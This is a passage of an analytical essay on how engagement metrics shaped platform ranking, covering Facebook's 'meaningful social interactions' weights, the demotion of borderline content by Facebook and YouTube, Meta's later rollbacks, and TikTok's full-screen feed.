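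Like the June 2017 policy, these rules affect creators' income. They should discourage people who make videos only for advertising money, but a video that earns none can still rank well, and its maker may profit from its audience in other ways.

The rules also require YouTube to recognize mass production, which is difficult when honest creators use similar methods. In *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators*, Constantin (2026) reports that some people who make their own videos but never appear on camera say the crackdown penalizes them too. YouTube has been testing surveys that ask viewers whether a video is AI slop. The answers could help it distinguish mass-produced videos from those creators' work, though not for its youngest viewers, who cannot fill in a survey.

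## Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" metric, 2017 to 2021

In January 2018 Facebook began ranking News Feed by *meaningful social interactions* (MSI), a weighted count of likes, reactions, comments and shares. It chose MSI, its main metric of the late 2010s, partly for the good of its users, and said the change would improve their wellbeing. Publishers and political parties adapted to MSI much as YouTube's creators had adapted to watch time, and within a year Facebook's own researchers were warning that it rewarded anger. Their warnings became public in 2021, after Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed internal documents to Congress and the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

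### Falling comments and a new goal

Comments, likes and reshares on Facebook fell throughout 2017. "Original broadcast" posts, in which people write about their own lives, had been declining for years, and nothing the company tried had stopped the decline. Hagey and Horwitz reported in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (The Wall Street Journal) that staff feared users might eventually leave altogether. One data scientist later wrote that the teams "never really figured out why metrics declined", though they came to suspect that video and other professional material was part of the problem.

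Another employee thought ranking itself might discourage personal posts. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, describes the employee's May 2018 slideshow, "Is Ranking Good?". The employee reasoned that people readily accept distant acquaintances as friends because a ranked feed hides posts that don't interest them, and that they become less willing to share personal news as their friend lists grow. Some colleagues disagreed in the comments.

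Facebook publicly justified the change with research that found passive viewing worse for wellbeing than interacting with other people. On 11 January 2018, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg announced that product teams would change their goal from helping people find relevant content to helping them have more meaningful social interactions, Fortune (2018) reported. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. In an internal training video, an employee gave both an ethical and a commercial reason for cutting back on video, saying that "people will probably leave the app if it's bad for them."

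The two reasons are compatible, but they require different evidence. A count of comments can show whether people have started commenting again, but not whether they feel better.

### Setting the weights in a month

Facebook settled on the new goal in November 2017 and wanted a working metric by the end of the year. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, draws on an internal note of 21 December in which staff explained how they set the metric's weights in a little over a month. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about the feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. Respondents cared more about who responded to them than about the form of the response. Many placed little value on having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as an exchange between the sharer and the sharer's friends.

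Staff also used experiments that gave some posts a few more likes or comments than usual. From the results, they estimated how many more original posts people would write after receiving each kind of feedback. This was a sensible way to find out what would reverse the decline in posting, but feedback that encourages people to post more doesn't necessarily make anyone happier.

Jenna Burrell, research director at the nonprofit Data & Society, noticed another gap. The note mentions no survey about the posts themselves or the comments people might leave on them. Someone who tells a surveyor that comments from friends are meaningful is presumably thinking of friendly ones, but the formula gave the same value to any comment that was long enough.

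### What an argument was worth

For the first half of 2018, a like was worth 1 point. A reaction emoji, such as "love" or "angry", was worth 5, as was a reshare with no added text. A "significant" comment, message or reshare was worth 30. It was significant if it had at least five different tokens, which are roughly words. A message or reshare also qualified if it had a photo or video. Metz reports that accepting an event invitation was worth 15 points, while Hagey and Horwitz report 30.

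The table applies these weights to two invented posts that Facebook shows to equal numbers of people. One is a photograph of a cousin's graduation, and the other is a claim that the council plans to ban dogs from the park.

| Interaction | Points each | Photograph | Dog ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | 1 | 40 | 5 |
| Reactions | 5 | 10 ("love") | 12 ("angry") |
| Reshares without text | 5 | 0 | 3 |
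| Significant comments | 30 | 4 | 15 |
| Total points | | 210 | 530 |

The post about the dog ban scores two and a half times as much as the photograph, although it gets 35 responses and the photograph gets 54. Comments supply 450 of the dog ban post's 530 points, and they would supply just as many if the neighbours were insulting each other.

Facebook then adjusted the total for how close the people were, multiplying it by 0.5 if they were only members of the same group and by 0.3 if they were strangers. If friends count in full, an argument about the dog ban scores 159 among strangers, which puts it below the photograph, and 265 among members of a neighbourhood group, which keeps it above.

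These points measured interactions that had already happened. To rank a feed, Facebook had to predict them, including some by people other than the viewer. "Downstream MSI" raised a post's rank if the system predicted that people would comment on it or share it as it passed along a chain of reshares. Suppose the system predicts that each of the dog ban's three reshares will attract five significant comments from the sharer's friends. At full value, those comments add 450 points, so even the argument among strangers reaches 609, almost three times the photograph's score. Facebook hasn't published the weight it gave this term, so full value is an assumption. But any positive weight gave extra credit for reshares, which many people in the company's own survey had said they valued little.

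### Usage in the first year

Facebook ran three tests of MSI at different strengths on some users before the launch, according to its spokeswoman. Fortune's *People spend less time on Facebook after news feed changes* (2018), published at the end of January, put the drop in time spent on Facebook at roughly 5%. That was less than three weeks after the announcement, so the figure can only describe the first effects. Tests in August showed that MSI had slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of daily users.

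A November 2019 research note that Metz quotes also described MSI's effect in 2018 as "beneficial for most metrics", including revenue and the time people spent looking at News Feed. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform declined. Both may be right, since people can spend less time on Facebook overall but more time in News Feed.

The benefits for usage varied by country and didn't last. By April 2018, staff had found that reliance on MSI was reducing the number of people in India who used Facebook daily on Android phones. By the end of September, the company was mixing MSI with more recommended video in 11 countries. In early 2019, about a year after the launch, the ranking team concluded that optimizing for MSI was no longer an effective way to increase sessions and that ranking public content worked better.

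There is less evidence for the promised gain in wellbeing. According to one internal memo, users found posts shared by close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances, which supports part of the original idea. But when Facebook repeatedly surveyed users in the summer of 2018, many felt the quality of their feeds had declined. According to Iyer and Schroeder's *What Can We Learn from the First Studies of Facebook's and Instagram's Roles* (2023), an internal study of large ranking changes found no effect on people's general sense of meaningfulness or wellbeing, though answers to such broad questions seldom shift when ranking changes. Facebook thus had experimental evidence that MSI increased usage, but the case that it made people happier rested mostly on general research on active and passive use.

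### Complaints from publishers and parties

In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain that the most divisive material was spreading furthest. His example was a BuzzFeed list of 21 remarks that nearly all white people have supposedly made. Facebook users had shared it 13,000 times and left 16,000 comments, many of them attacking BuzzFeed for publishing it or arguing about race. BuzzFeed's posts about animals and self-care had trouble finding an audience. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

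He had a commercial interest. Comscore estimated that BuzzFeed's traffic fell 13% from the second half of 2017 to the first half of 2018, and that other publishers lost more, including the right-wing site Breitbart, which lost 46%.

Facebook's researchers found some support for the complaint in their own data. In a November 2018 memo, "Does Facebook reward outrage?", they found that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they had more negative comments, and that the same was true for 13 other popular publishers and domains. This correlation doesn't show that either caused the other, because shocking news could attract both clicks and angry comments. Cunningham and colleagues note that Zuckerberg wrote the same year that people engage more with material that comes close to breaking the platform's rules, even when they say they dislike it.

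In April 2019, two Facebook researchers reported that political parties in Europe had described the same incentive to the company. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50% negative to 80% negative because of the new ranking. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents drew the most engagement. The researchers wrote that the parties "claim that they 'try not to'" but in the end used what worked. Facebook heard similar complaints from parties in Taiwan and India.

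These are the parties' own explanations of their behaviour, and no experiment tested them. A party that has become more negative has a motive to blame an algorithm, but few parties would gain from falsely admitting that they now post mostly negative material.

Hagey and Horwitz also cite the security firm Constella Intelligence, which found that insults and threats on Spanish public pages about politics rose by 43% over 15 months. This is weaker evidence against MSI because the period began before Facebook changed its ranking. It also followed the clashes over Catalan separatism in the autumn of 2017, and that conflict could have caused much of the rise.

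Outside data show that the news on Facebook changed after 2018 but can't isolate the reason. The tracking company NewsWhip found that engagement with stories in early 2019 was 50% higher than in 2018 and about 10% higher than in 2017. "Angry" was the most common reaction to political stories. Nieman Lab's *One year in* (2019), which summarized those figures, acknowledged that the same stories might have risen without help from the ranking. *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024) also found that as engagement rose, liberals' and conservatives' news became more segregated and lower in quality.

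*Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) comes closer to measuring an effect by comparing people's feeds with a statistical forecast of what they would have contained without each of three ranking changes between 2016 and 2021. The 2018 change had the largest effect on the political share of feeds, and that effect was immediate and lasting. A likely reason is that controversy produces the comments that MSI counts, which kept political posts in feeds while posts from Pages generally declined. Facebook did not assign the change at random, so the estimate depends on the accuracy of the forecast.

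### The angry reaction, from five points to zero

One employee foresaw part of the problem before the launch, asking on an internal message board in late 2017 whether weighting reactions at five times a like would fill the feed with controversy. The employee reasoned that a post about buying a coffee would get a few likes, while one headed "Steve Bannon Punches Hillary" would get angry faces and therefore be shown far more widely. Colleagues replied that this was possible but that Facebook was working hard not to promote posts that fish for engagement.

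Facebook took almost three years to remove the weight. The table takes its dates from the account Canal Meio published and the 1.5-point value from Metz.

| Date | Angry | Other reactions |
|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | 5 | 5 |
| December 2019 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020, before the autumn | 1.5 | Same as angry |
| Approved in September 2020 | 0 | "Haha", "wow" and "sad" 1; "love" and "care" 2 |

The evidence for the change built up slowly. In April 2019 an employee was collecting examples of politicians using angry reactions as a weapon, but had little data. By November, researchers had found that "angry", "haha" and "wow" were more common on political misinformation, toxic political posts and anti-vaccine material than on other political and health posts. In January 2020 Facebook reduced the weight of all reactions but kept their weights equal, because staff were reluctant to value some emotions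 more than others.

A July 2020 study gave staff a better reason to distinguish between reactions. It found that the more "haha" reactions a political post had, the less likely its viewers were to consider it trustworthy, important or good for their community. Staff were still unsure whether to weight the angry reaction at 0 or 0.5. They asked the communications department which would be easier to defend in public, and chose zero.

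Nieman Lab (2021), drawing on the leaked documents, reports that after Facebook cut the weight on anger reactions to zero, users saw less misinformation, disturbing material and graphic violence, and were as active as before. Nieman Lab does not give the size of these effects or explain how Facebook measured them. If the finding is right, the extra weight on anger had been spreading bad material without making people more active.

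The change did not alter the largest weights. If comments and reshares kept their 2018 values, the photograph would score 180 points under the new reaction weights and the argument about the dog ban would score 470, still more than twice as much.

High scores also made it harder to demote harmful posts. Facebook could halve the score of a post it thought harmful, which normally pushed the post well down the feed. But a few posts had scores as high as a billion, and halving those scores still left them at the top. "Scary thought: civic demotions not working", one employee wrote.

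### Reshares and the fixes Facebook refused

Researchers worried at least as much about reshares as about angry reactions. Some wrote in internal memos that "misinformation, toxicity, and violent content are inordinately prevalent among reshares". Participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe saw the same pattern at several platforms. Sharing was most strongly associated with low quality for posts that had passed through long chains of reshares or had high predicted downstream engagement.

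In April 2019 a Facebook data scientist proposed reducing the spread of "deep reshares", meaning posts that reach someone who is neither a friend nor a follower of the original poster. Such a rule doesn't require anyone to decide whether a post is true, and it works in languages where a company has few fact-checkers. However, it slows a useful warning as much as a rumour.

In the spring of 2020, Facebook reduced the downstream term for political and health posts after early tests showed that this helped limit the spread of false material. Its integrity team, which worked to improve the quality and trustworthiness of content, then proposed extending the change to all subjects.

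Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on these problems, presented the proposal to Zuckerberg that April. She told colleagues afterwards, "Mark doesn't think we could go broad". He was open to testing it, but Facebook would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

That condition was almost impossible to meet. An argument under a false post raised MSI, so any fix that prevented the argument would lower it. Zuckerberg was using the flawed metric to decide whether to correct it. He had reason to be cautious, because a fall in MSI could also mean fewer conversations between friends, and the metric could not distinguish the two. Surveys about particular posts or counts of misinformation could, but Facebook would have had to let such measures outweigh MSI.

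Facebook was more willing to try such measures in countries it considered at risk of violence. An internal announcement, Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, sets out a month-long test in most of the highest-risk countries outside the United States. Three groups, together 3% of users, would each get a different treatment, and a further 1% would serve as the control group:

- a speed limit on posts moving quickly down a chain of reshares
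- a demotion for posts at least two reshares from the original
- removal of the downstream term for all posts, whatever their subject

The third treatment was necessary because Facebook's software failed to recognize many political posts in these countries, so a rule limited to political posts protected people there less. The staff planned to measure inflammatory content and misinformation alongside MSI and sessions. They had already used the second treatment in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia and considered it effective. Horwitz told an audience at Harvard that, in Facebook's research, slowing the fastest-spreading posts to the speed of the 85th percentile had produced a "double digit" reduction in known misinformation, according to Harvard Gazette's *Reporter details dark inner workings of Facebook* (2021).

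Commercial caution was an obstacle to changes in ranking, and political reactions could also affect the outcome. According to an internal Facebook document, public policy staff usually reviewed significant changes to the algorithms.

When US senators asked about its metrics in April 2021, Facebook (2021) answered that its evaluation of employees was "holistic" and did not depend on any single goal. It added that it would not consider a team successful if the team's changes increased both engagement and problematic content. Stepanov's account of the April 2020 meeting suggests that, for at least one important decision, a loss of MSI was enough to stop a change.

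Facebook did make other changes to the metric. In the autumn of 2020 it planned to stop counting deleted comments and comments of a single character. Iyer and Schroeder write that the company eventually reduced the effect of comments and shares on ranking for all posts, after tests had shown that weaker incentives for engagement led to fewer reports of bullying and fewer views of misinformation and graphic violence. Iyer had worked on such studies at Facebook. Those findings are the best evidence that the weights themselves did harm, because the tests changed the ranking instead of comparing different kinds of posts.

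### Facebook's defence

Facebook's spokeswoman told Metz that MSI was not a "sea change" because the ranking had already used likes, comments and shares. She also said that research and tests had preceded it. Both points are fair. Some of the anger in people's feeds in 2018 would have appeared under the old formula, and year-to-year comparisons do not show how much the new weights added. But tests on a subset of users could not show what BuzzFeed or a Polish political party would post once the new ranking applied to all users.

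Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, argued that people will find ways to exploit any optimization, and that this was why Facebook had an integrity team. His description of the problem is reasonable, but it also makes rejecting that team's proposals harder to justify.

Facebook objected most strongly to the idea that the 2018 change had divided society. In a 2021 memo to employees, *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, the company pointed out that polarization in the United States began rising decades before social media existed, that it had fallen in several countries where many people used social media, and that divisive material also circulated on messaging services that do no ranking. The company conceded that the change made people more likely to see posts from a "rogue uncle" with extreme views.

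These are good arguments against treating Facebook as the main cause of polarization. But the researchers' narrower warnings were mostly about which posts the formula promoted and what publishers and parties then chose to make, and a long trend in American opinion is weak evidence about either.

Experiments have not settled the larger question either. Iyer and Schroeder discuss studies that altered people's feeds for three months around the 2020 US election and found no significant effect on political attitudes. They argue that such attitudes rarely change that quickly, and that participants still had the same politicians, news media and friends as everyone else. One study removed reshared posts, which substantially reduced the political material people saw from untrustworthy sources but did not significantly change their attitudes.

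### Political posts since 2021

After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, Facebook became willing to give up engagement on political posts. That February, Stepanov and Gupta (2021) announced in *Political Content in Feeds* that Facebook would test showing less politics to a small share of users in Canada, Brazil and Indonesia, and soon afterwards in the United States. In August they reported that some kinds of engagement were better signs of value than others. Facebook would put less emphasis on how likely people were to comment on or share a political post, and more on how likely they were to give negative feedback.

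The announcement understated the change. Techdirt's *Incredibly, Facebook Is Still Figuring Out That Content Moderation At Scale Is Impossible* quotes a January 2023 Wall Street Journal report that Facebook had entirely removed predicted comments and shares from the ranking of such posts. This went further than the proposal Zuckerberg had declined to apply broadly in 2020, but it covered only some subjects. People used Facebook less as a result, which the company accepted. Backstrom explained that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the disadvantages of engagement-based metrics had come to outweigh the benefits.

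In surveys, people who experienced the change said they saw less content that they did not find valuable. Facebook applied the change worldwide in July 2022.

In late 2021 Zuckerberg and the board, tired of accusations of bias and censorship, told staff to demote posts on "sensitive" subjects as much as possible, according to the same report, as extracted on Election Law Blog. Views of established news publishers such as CNN and Fox News then fell more than views of outlets that users trusted less. Complaints about misinformation rose, and donations through Facebook's fundraising tool fell in the first half of 2022.

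Removing the engagement weights had taken away an advantage that provocative political posts had over calmer ones. Heavy demotion of political content was blunter and penalized both. An internal presentation warned that most users wanted to see at least as much political content as they already did, and objected mainly to divisiveness and misinformation. The share of Americans who thought Facebook was bad for politics stayed at about 60%. Staff calculated that heavy demotion would have a "high and inefficient cost", and by the summer of 2022 Meta had chosen a more gradual approach, The Washington Times (2023) reported.

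In April 2023 Meta said it was continuing to replace engagement with predictions of what people would call informative or worth their time in surveys. Politics then made up less than 3% of what people saw in their feeds. News became less visible over the same period, and *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* describes the concern that people who see less news may be easier to misinform.

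Meta reversed direction on political content in January 2025. According to *Our Approach to Political Content*, which Meta updated that September, the company treats political posts more like any others and may again recommend them from accounts people don't follow, though users can choose to see fewer. The policy does not specify whether predicted comments and shares again count in ranking political posts.

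## Engagement near the policy line and the demotion of borderline content, from 2018

In November 2018, ten months after Facebook adopted meaningful social interactions, Mark Zuckerberg published a note about how the company deals with harmful posts. Part of it concerns borderline content, which is allowed but comes close to breaking a platform's rules. Zuckerberg wrote that, according to Facebook's research, the closer a post comes to the line, the more people engage with it on average, even when they say afterwards that they did not like it. The Dutch Ministry of Health (2020) published an email from a Facebook employee that contains the note's full text.

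Zuckerberg wrote that the pattern appeared in almost every category of content. Photographs with revealing clothes or suggestive poses had drawn more engagement on average, as had offensive posts that fell short of Facebook's definition of hate speech. He suspected the same was true of the groups people joined.

Zuckerberg argued that a stricter rule would leave the incentive in place, because the pattern seemed to exist wherever Facebook drew the line. If the company banned the most provocative posts, those just inside the new limit would draw the most engagement, and people who wanted an audience would aim for that limit instead. He proposed to change the incentive by showing a post to fewer people the closer it came to the line.

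### When a penalty reverses the incentive

Let x be a post's closeness to the line, from 0 for a harmless post to 1 for one that only just obeys the rules. Let e(x) be the engagement the post gets when the platform does not intervene, and d(x) the share of that engagement it keeps after demotion. Its creator then receives:

r(x) = e(x) × d(x)

Zuckerberg's claim is that e rises with x. Creators gain by becoming milder only if r falls as x rises, which requires:

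e′(x)/e(x) + d′(x)/d(x) < 0

With each small step towards the line, the percentage lost to demotion must exceed the percentage gained from extra engagement. Zuckerberg gave no figures for the curve, so the numbers below are invented. Each cell shows the engagement a post receives, with the demotion factor in brackets.

| Closeness x | No penalty | Weak penalty | Steep penalty | Penalty above a cutoff |
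|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 (×1) | 100 (×1) | 100 (×1) |
| 0.25 | 120 | 108 (×0.9) | 96 (×0.8) | 120 (×1) |
| 0.5 | 160 | 128 (×0.8) | 88 (×0.55) | 160 (×1) |
| 0.75 | 240 | 168 (×0.7) | 72 (×0.3) | 48 (×0.2) |
| 1 | 400 | 240 (×0.6) | 60 (×0.15) | 80 (×0.2) |

The weak penalty cuts the most provocative post's engagement by 40%, but that post still gets 2.4 times as much engagement as a harmless one. Under the steep penalty, engagement falls steadily as a post gets closer to the policy line. Under the cutoff, the most provocative posts do badly, but engagement peaks at 0.5, which in effect becomes a new line for creators to approach.

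Facebook penalized posts by halving their scores, which was far too weak a penalty for the highest-scoring ones. According to The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, the average post scored a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist found that scores had no upper limit. A post with a billion points would still score about a million times the average after the penalty.

### Evidence that engagement rises near the line

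Most of the leaked evidence measures the quality of posts rather than how close they come to breaking a rule. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal Facebook analysis from 2019 in which posts with higher predicted engagement were significantly more likely to count as low quality on the company's own scale. Another, from 2020, compared posts' reach with survey answers. Posts with very high reach, especially the top 1 or 2%, were more likely than usual to be rated "bad for the world" and less likely to be rated "good for the world".

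Such comparisons can mislead if they include only posts that people saw. If a feed shows a post only when its combined engagement and quality scores are high enough, a poor post must be very engaging to appear, while a good one can appear with modest engagement. Quality and engagement would then seem to conflict among the posts shown, even if they were unrelated in the whole pool. Cunningham and colleagues give this warning themselves, but many of the platform staff at their workshop still believed that the conflict was real and large, though not universal.

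An independent experiment avoided the problem by changing what people saw. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, used a browser extension to hide toxic material from a random group of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube users for six weeks. According to ProMarket's *How toxic content drives user engagement on social media* (2025), the extension hid anything that, by a model's estimate, at least 2 in 10 people would find rude, disrespectful or unreasonable. The group spent less time on the platforms and saw fewer advertisements. This supports the idea that unpleasant material holds attention. But rude comments can be far from breaking any rule, and the experiment did not measure how engagement changes as posts get closer to breaking one.

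YouTube disputes that Zuckerberg's claim applies to its site. In his 2021 post for YouTube, Cristos Goodrow wrote that the company had seen no evidence that borderline videos were more engaging on average than others. As an example, he said that people upload far more videos saying the Earth is flat than saying it is round, but the flat-earth videos get far fewer views on average. By then, however, YouTube had been demoting flat-earth videos for more than two years, which would itself reduce their views. Goodrow also compared different kinds of video, while Zuckerberg's claim was about posts becoming more extreme within a category. A conspiracy video may get less engagement than a music video, yet adding a more alarming accusation may still increase its engagement.

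### Raters, classifiers and multipliers

Platforms had demoted content long before Zuckerberg's note, in which he added a general reason for doing so. YouTube built classifiers in 2011 to keep racy or violent videos out of recommendations, and both YouTube and Facebook had acted against clickbait or tabloid material.

To identify borderline content, YouTube first has outside evaluators assess videos using public guidelines. They consider, among other things, whether a video is inaccurate, deceptive, insensitive or intolerant, and whether it could cause harm. YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* explains that each video gets up to nine opinions, and that doctors advise on medical claims. YouTube trains models on the evaluators' consensus, which then review hundreds of thousands of hours of video a day. YouTube demotes any video that the models class as borderline.

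Facebook applied demotions as multipliers on a post's ranking score. According to Meta's *Types of Content We Demote* (2025), the strength of a demotion can depend on the system's confidence and how often the author has broken the rules. Meta's *Content Likely Violating our Community Standards* says that the company also demotes posts that probably break its rules, in areas such as hate speech, scams and graphic violence, before anyone has confirmed a violation. If the violation is confirmed, Meta removes the post.

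### YouTube's policy of January 2019

In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer borderline videos and fewer videos that could misinform people in harmful ways. Its examples were false cures for serious illnesses, claims that the Earth is flat and blatant falsehoods about the attacks of 11 September 2001. The policy covered less than 1% of the site's content. The videos stayed online, and people could still find them through search or see them in recommendations if they subscribed to the channel.

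Google's *Our ongoing work to tackle hate* (2019) reports that by June, views of borderline videos from recommendations had fallen by more than 50% in the United States. In December, after more than 30 changes to the system, YouTube reported an average fall of 70% in watch time. The two figures do not form a trend because they measure different things.

The 70% figure covers only the time Americans spent watching recommended videos that YouTube considered borderline or harmfully misleading and that came from channels they did not subscribe to. YouTube compared the daily average for 17 September to 14 October 2019 with the level in January, when the policy began. The figure excludes viewing through search, subscriptions and links on other sites, as well as videos that the classifier missed. Later versions were less precise. A YouTube fact sheet describes a 70% drop in watch time on "non-subscribed,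 recommended content", which, taken literally, would include all recommended videos from those channels, whether or not they were borderline.

Without a holdout, the comparison also cannot rule out other causes, such as fading interest in a particular conspiracy theory. But a fall of that size within nine months, on exactly the route YouTube had changed, is hard to explain without the policy. The fall does not show whether people watched less of this material in total or believed it less.

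YouTube had extended its policy of demoting borderline videos to every market by March 2021. It aimed to keep recommendation-driven views of these videos below 0.5% of all views. At the 4 billion daily views YouTube reported in 2012, that would allow up to 20 million a day.

Popular Science's *YouTube’s extremist rabbit holes are deep but narrow* reports that outside researchers found, after the change, that most users do not see hateful videos, but that the site can strengthen echo chambers among the few who do. The exemption for subscribers may explain this, because a policy limited to unfamiliar channels protects people who have never sought such videos but has little effect on those who already subscribe to the channels that make them.

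### Objections to demotion

Critics object that demotion is hard to detect, because an author finds out when a platform removes a post but sees only a smaller audience when it demotes one. In September 2021, *Sharing Our Content Distribution Guidelines* (Stepanov, 2021) announced Facebook's first published list of what it demotes. The company still withheld the size of the penalties. Press Gazette's *Facebook shares publisher dos and don’ts to avoid content demotion* quoted Jason Hirsch, Facebook's head of integrity policy, as saying this was "for adversarial reasons". His concern is reasonable, since anyone who knows exactly where a penalty starts can stop just short of it. But it justifies secrecy about thresholds better than secrecy about how far demotions had actually reduced the spread of harmful posts, which New America's *Facebook Releases Information on Algorithmic Content Ranking,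 but More Transparency Is Needed* asked Facebook to disclose.

Such secrecy can hide ranking failures. For six months, Facebook's systems failed to suppress posts containing nudity, violence and Russian state propaganda, according to Search Engine Land's *Facebook confirms ‘massive ranking failure’*. Outsiders learned of the failure in 2022 from an internal document that The Verge obtained.

Secrecy also encourages people to suspect demotion where there may be none. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) examined posts about Donald Trump and about Israel and Palestine. Oppositional posts earned more likes, shares and saves per view, which users may take as a sign that TikTok is demoting the posts. The audit found no reduction in reach and presented a mobilized audience as the more likely explanation. It did not rule out suppression, because a platform could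 demote the posts that provoke strong reactions.

Classifiers also make mistakes, and when borderline content is rare, a larger share of demotions are wrong. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 videos are borderline, and a classifier catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 2% of the rest. It demotes 900 borderline videos and 1,980 acceptable ones, so more than two-thirds of the demotions are wrong. Human review would still leave errors, since Zuckerberg wrote in his note that Facebook's reviewers had an error rate above 1 in 10 for some kinds of content. Defenders of demotion can reply that a wrong demotion does less damage than a wrong removal, and that a platform can use a mild penalty when it is unsure. But a mild penalty may be too weak to reverse the incentive to post borderline content.

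Others object to who decides what is borderline. When YouTube announced its policy, Holtvluwer predicted in *YouTube attempts to improve recommendations by burying controversial, borderline content* that without clear standards it would gradually push unconventional voices out of public debate. FIRE, an American free-speech group, argues that platforms should have narrow, well-defined rules so that enforcement depends less on opinion. YouTube partly answers these objections by making its rating guidelines public. Most people would agree on how to rate a video promoting a false cancer cure, but the phrase "insensitive or intolerant" leaves much more to the evaluator's judgment. Narrow rules, however, are easier to approach without breaking. Goodrow's reason for not simply removing borderline videos was that misinformation changes quickly and people often disagree about what it is. That disagreement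 also makes misinformation hard to demote fairly.

Finally, creators can make content that falls just short of what gets demoted. Zuckerberg's answer was a penalty that grows gradually, like the steep one in the table, but a system that sorts videos into borderline and acceptable works more like the table's cutoff. Neither company has published a measurement of whether creators' content became milder overall or only mild enough to avoid demotion. YouTube's 70% figure would look the same in both cases, because videos just below the classifier's threshold do not count as borderline.

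### What Meta and YouTube loosened

Meta began to retreat from the general demotion of borderline content before 2025. Its change log, *Content Distribution Guidelines* (2025), records that the company deleted its guideline on borderline content in October 2023 because it now took "a personalized ranking approach". Meta makes borderline posts less visible only to people "who prefer not to see" them. Zuckerberg had planned in 2018 to let people opt out of the general demotion. Meta's account of Feed ranking describes a control called "Reduce" that lets people adjust the demotion of low-quality posts.

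Letting people choose weakens the original remedy. If the steep penalty from the table applies to posts shown to half of every audience but not to the other half, engagement rises from 100 for a harmless post to 108, 124, 156 and 230 at the line. Creators would again gain from every step toward the line. The effect would be worse if Meta inferred people's preferences from their engagement, since Zuckerberg's point was that people engage with borderline posts they dislike.

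In July 2025 Meta deleted fourteen more guidelines, including those on click-gap, sensationalist health posts, suspicious virality and "ad farms", which are pages that exist mainly to show advertisements. Meta gave a reason in the log for only one of the deletions, so it may still be applying some of the demotions without listing them. If Meta stopped demoting ad farms, it removed one of the two protections whose absence had mattered most in Facebook's long holdout test.

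Meta had also halved its automated removals after January 2025, from 35 million items in six months to 17.2 million. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, compared Facebook comments on 100 members of Congress in the six months before and after the change. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* reports the group's finding that violent threats rose from 1,800 to 7,600. But total comments also rose, from 2.2 million to 5.6 million, partly because Meta was recommending more political content. Threats per 100,000 comments rose by two-thirds, from about 82 to 136, while bullying stayed at about 713. Meta said its own data showed that the prevalence of hate speech was stable throughout 2025. The study's classifier was about 79% accurate, which is a weak basis for counting anything this rare. The study also cannot separate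 the effects of fewer removals from those of more political recommendations.

YouTube loosened its rules on which videos to remove. *YouTube will “protect free expression” by pulling back on content moderation*, which relays a 2025 New York Times report, says that moderators left up a video claiming that vaccines alter genes because they judged that the public interest outweighed the risk of harm. In mid-2025 YouTube still described its 2019 policy on recommendations on one of its pages, so such a video could stay online and still lose reach. By Zuckerberg's reasoning, looser rules make demotion more important because they leave more provocative videos for the system to recommend.

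Both companies have since used demotion for other purposes. In October 2026 YouTube began to favour original Shorts, its short videos, over re-uploaded copies, but gave creators no status screen to check whether they were affected (Rijo, 2026, *Re-uploaded Shorts lose reach as YouTube favours original clips*). On 2 December Meta said that realistic AI-generated images, video and audio without a label might no longer be eligible for recommendation, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Cuts Recommendation Reach for Unlabeled Realistic AI Content* (2026). These rules concern an item's origin, which is usually less contentious than how close it comes to hate speech or misinformation.

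Automated errors remain a problem. That autumn, Meta blamed its automated systems for wrongly restricting the campaign of Brazil's president Lula, the American protest coalition No Kings and a Florida Senate candidate (Wallace, 2026, *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings*). All three could see that something had happened and complain, which is much harder after a demotion.

The European Union's Digital Services Act partly addresses that difference. Since August 2023, it has required the largest platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language. Under Article 17, a platform must also give users specific reasons when it demotes their content for being illegal or for breaking its terms. Borderline content breaks no content rule, so a platform could argue that it owes the author no explanation unless its terms also cover what it demotes.

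## Short-video feeds and compulsive use, from 2018

In August 2018 the Chinese company ByteDance merged its short-video app TikTok with Musical.ly, a lip-syncing app popular with American teenagers. TikTok opens on the "For You" feed, which automatically plays one full-screen video at a time and shows another when the user swipes. Its ranking system selects almost everything users watch. At the time, most of what people saw on Facebook still came from friends, groups and Pages they had chosen, and YouTube viewers mostly picked from rows of thumbnails. TikTok predicts much the same behaviour as the older platforms, but its format lets it optimize for that behaviour more aggressively.

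### One video at a time

Short video helps a ranking system predict behaviour better and gives it more items to choose from, either of which can raise its metric further.

On a page of thumbnails, a person clicks one video and ignores the rest, perhaps without noticing them. In a full-screen feed, every video produces a viewing time, even if it is only half a second. *What Makes TikTok Tick*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that short clips also provide more of this data per hour. In an hour, a person can watch 240 15-second videos to the end, but only six ten-minute ones. In 2021 The Wall Street Journal created more than 100 automated accounts with interests such as yoga or forestry, and TikTok identified most of those interests in less than two hours.

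The pool of candidate videos is also very large, because users don't have to follow an account to see its videos. TikTok says that neither an account's follower count nor its earlier hits directly affect how its videos rank. In *TikTok's Secret Sauce*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan writes that every new video seems to get a small test audience, then larger ones if it does well.

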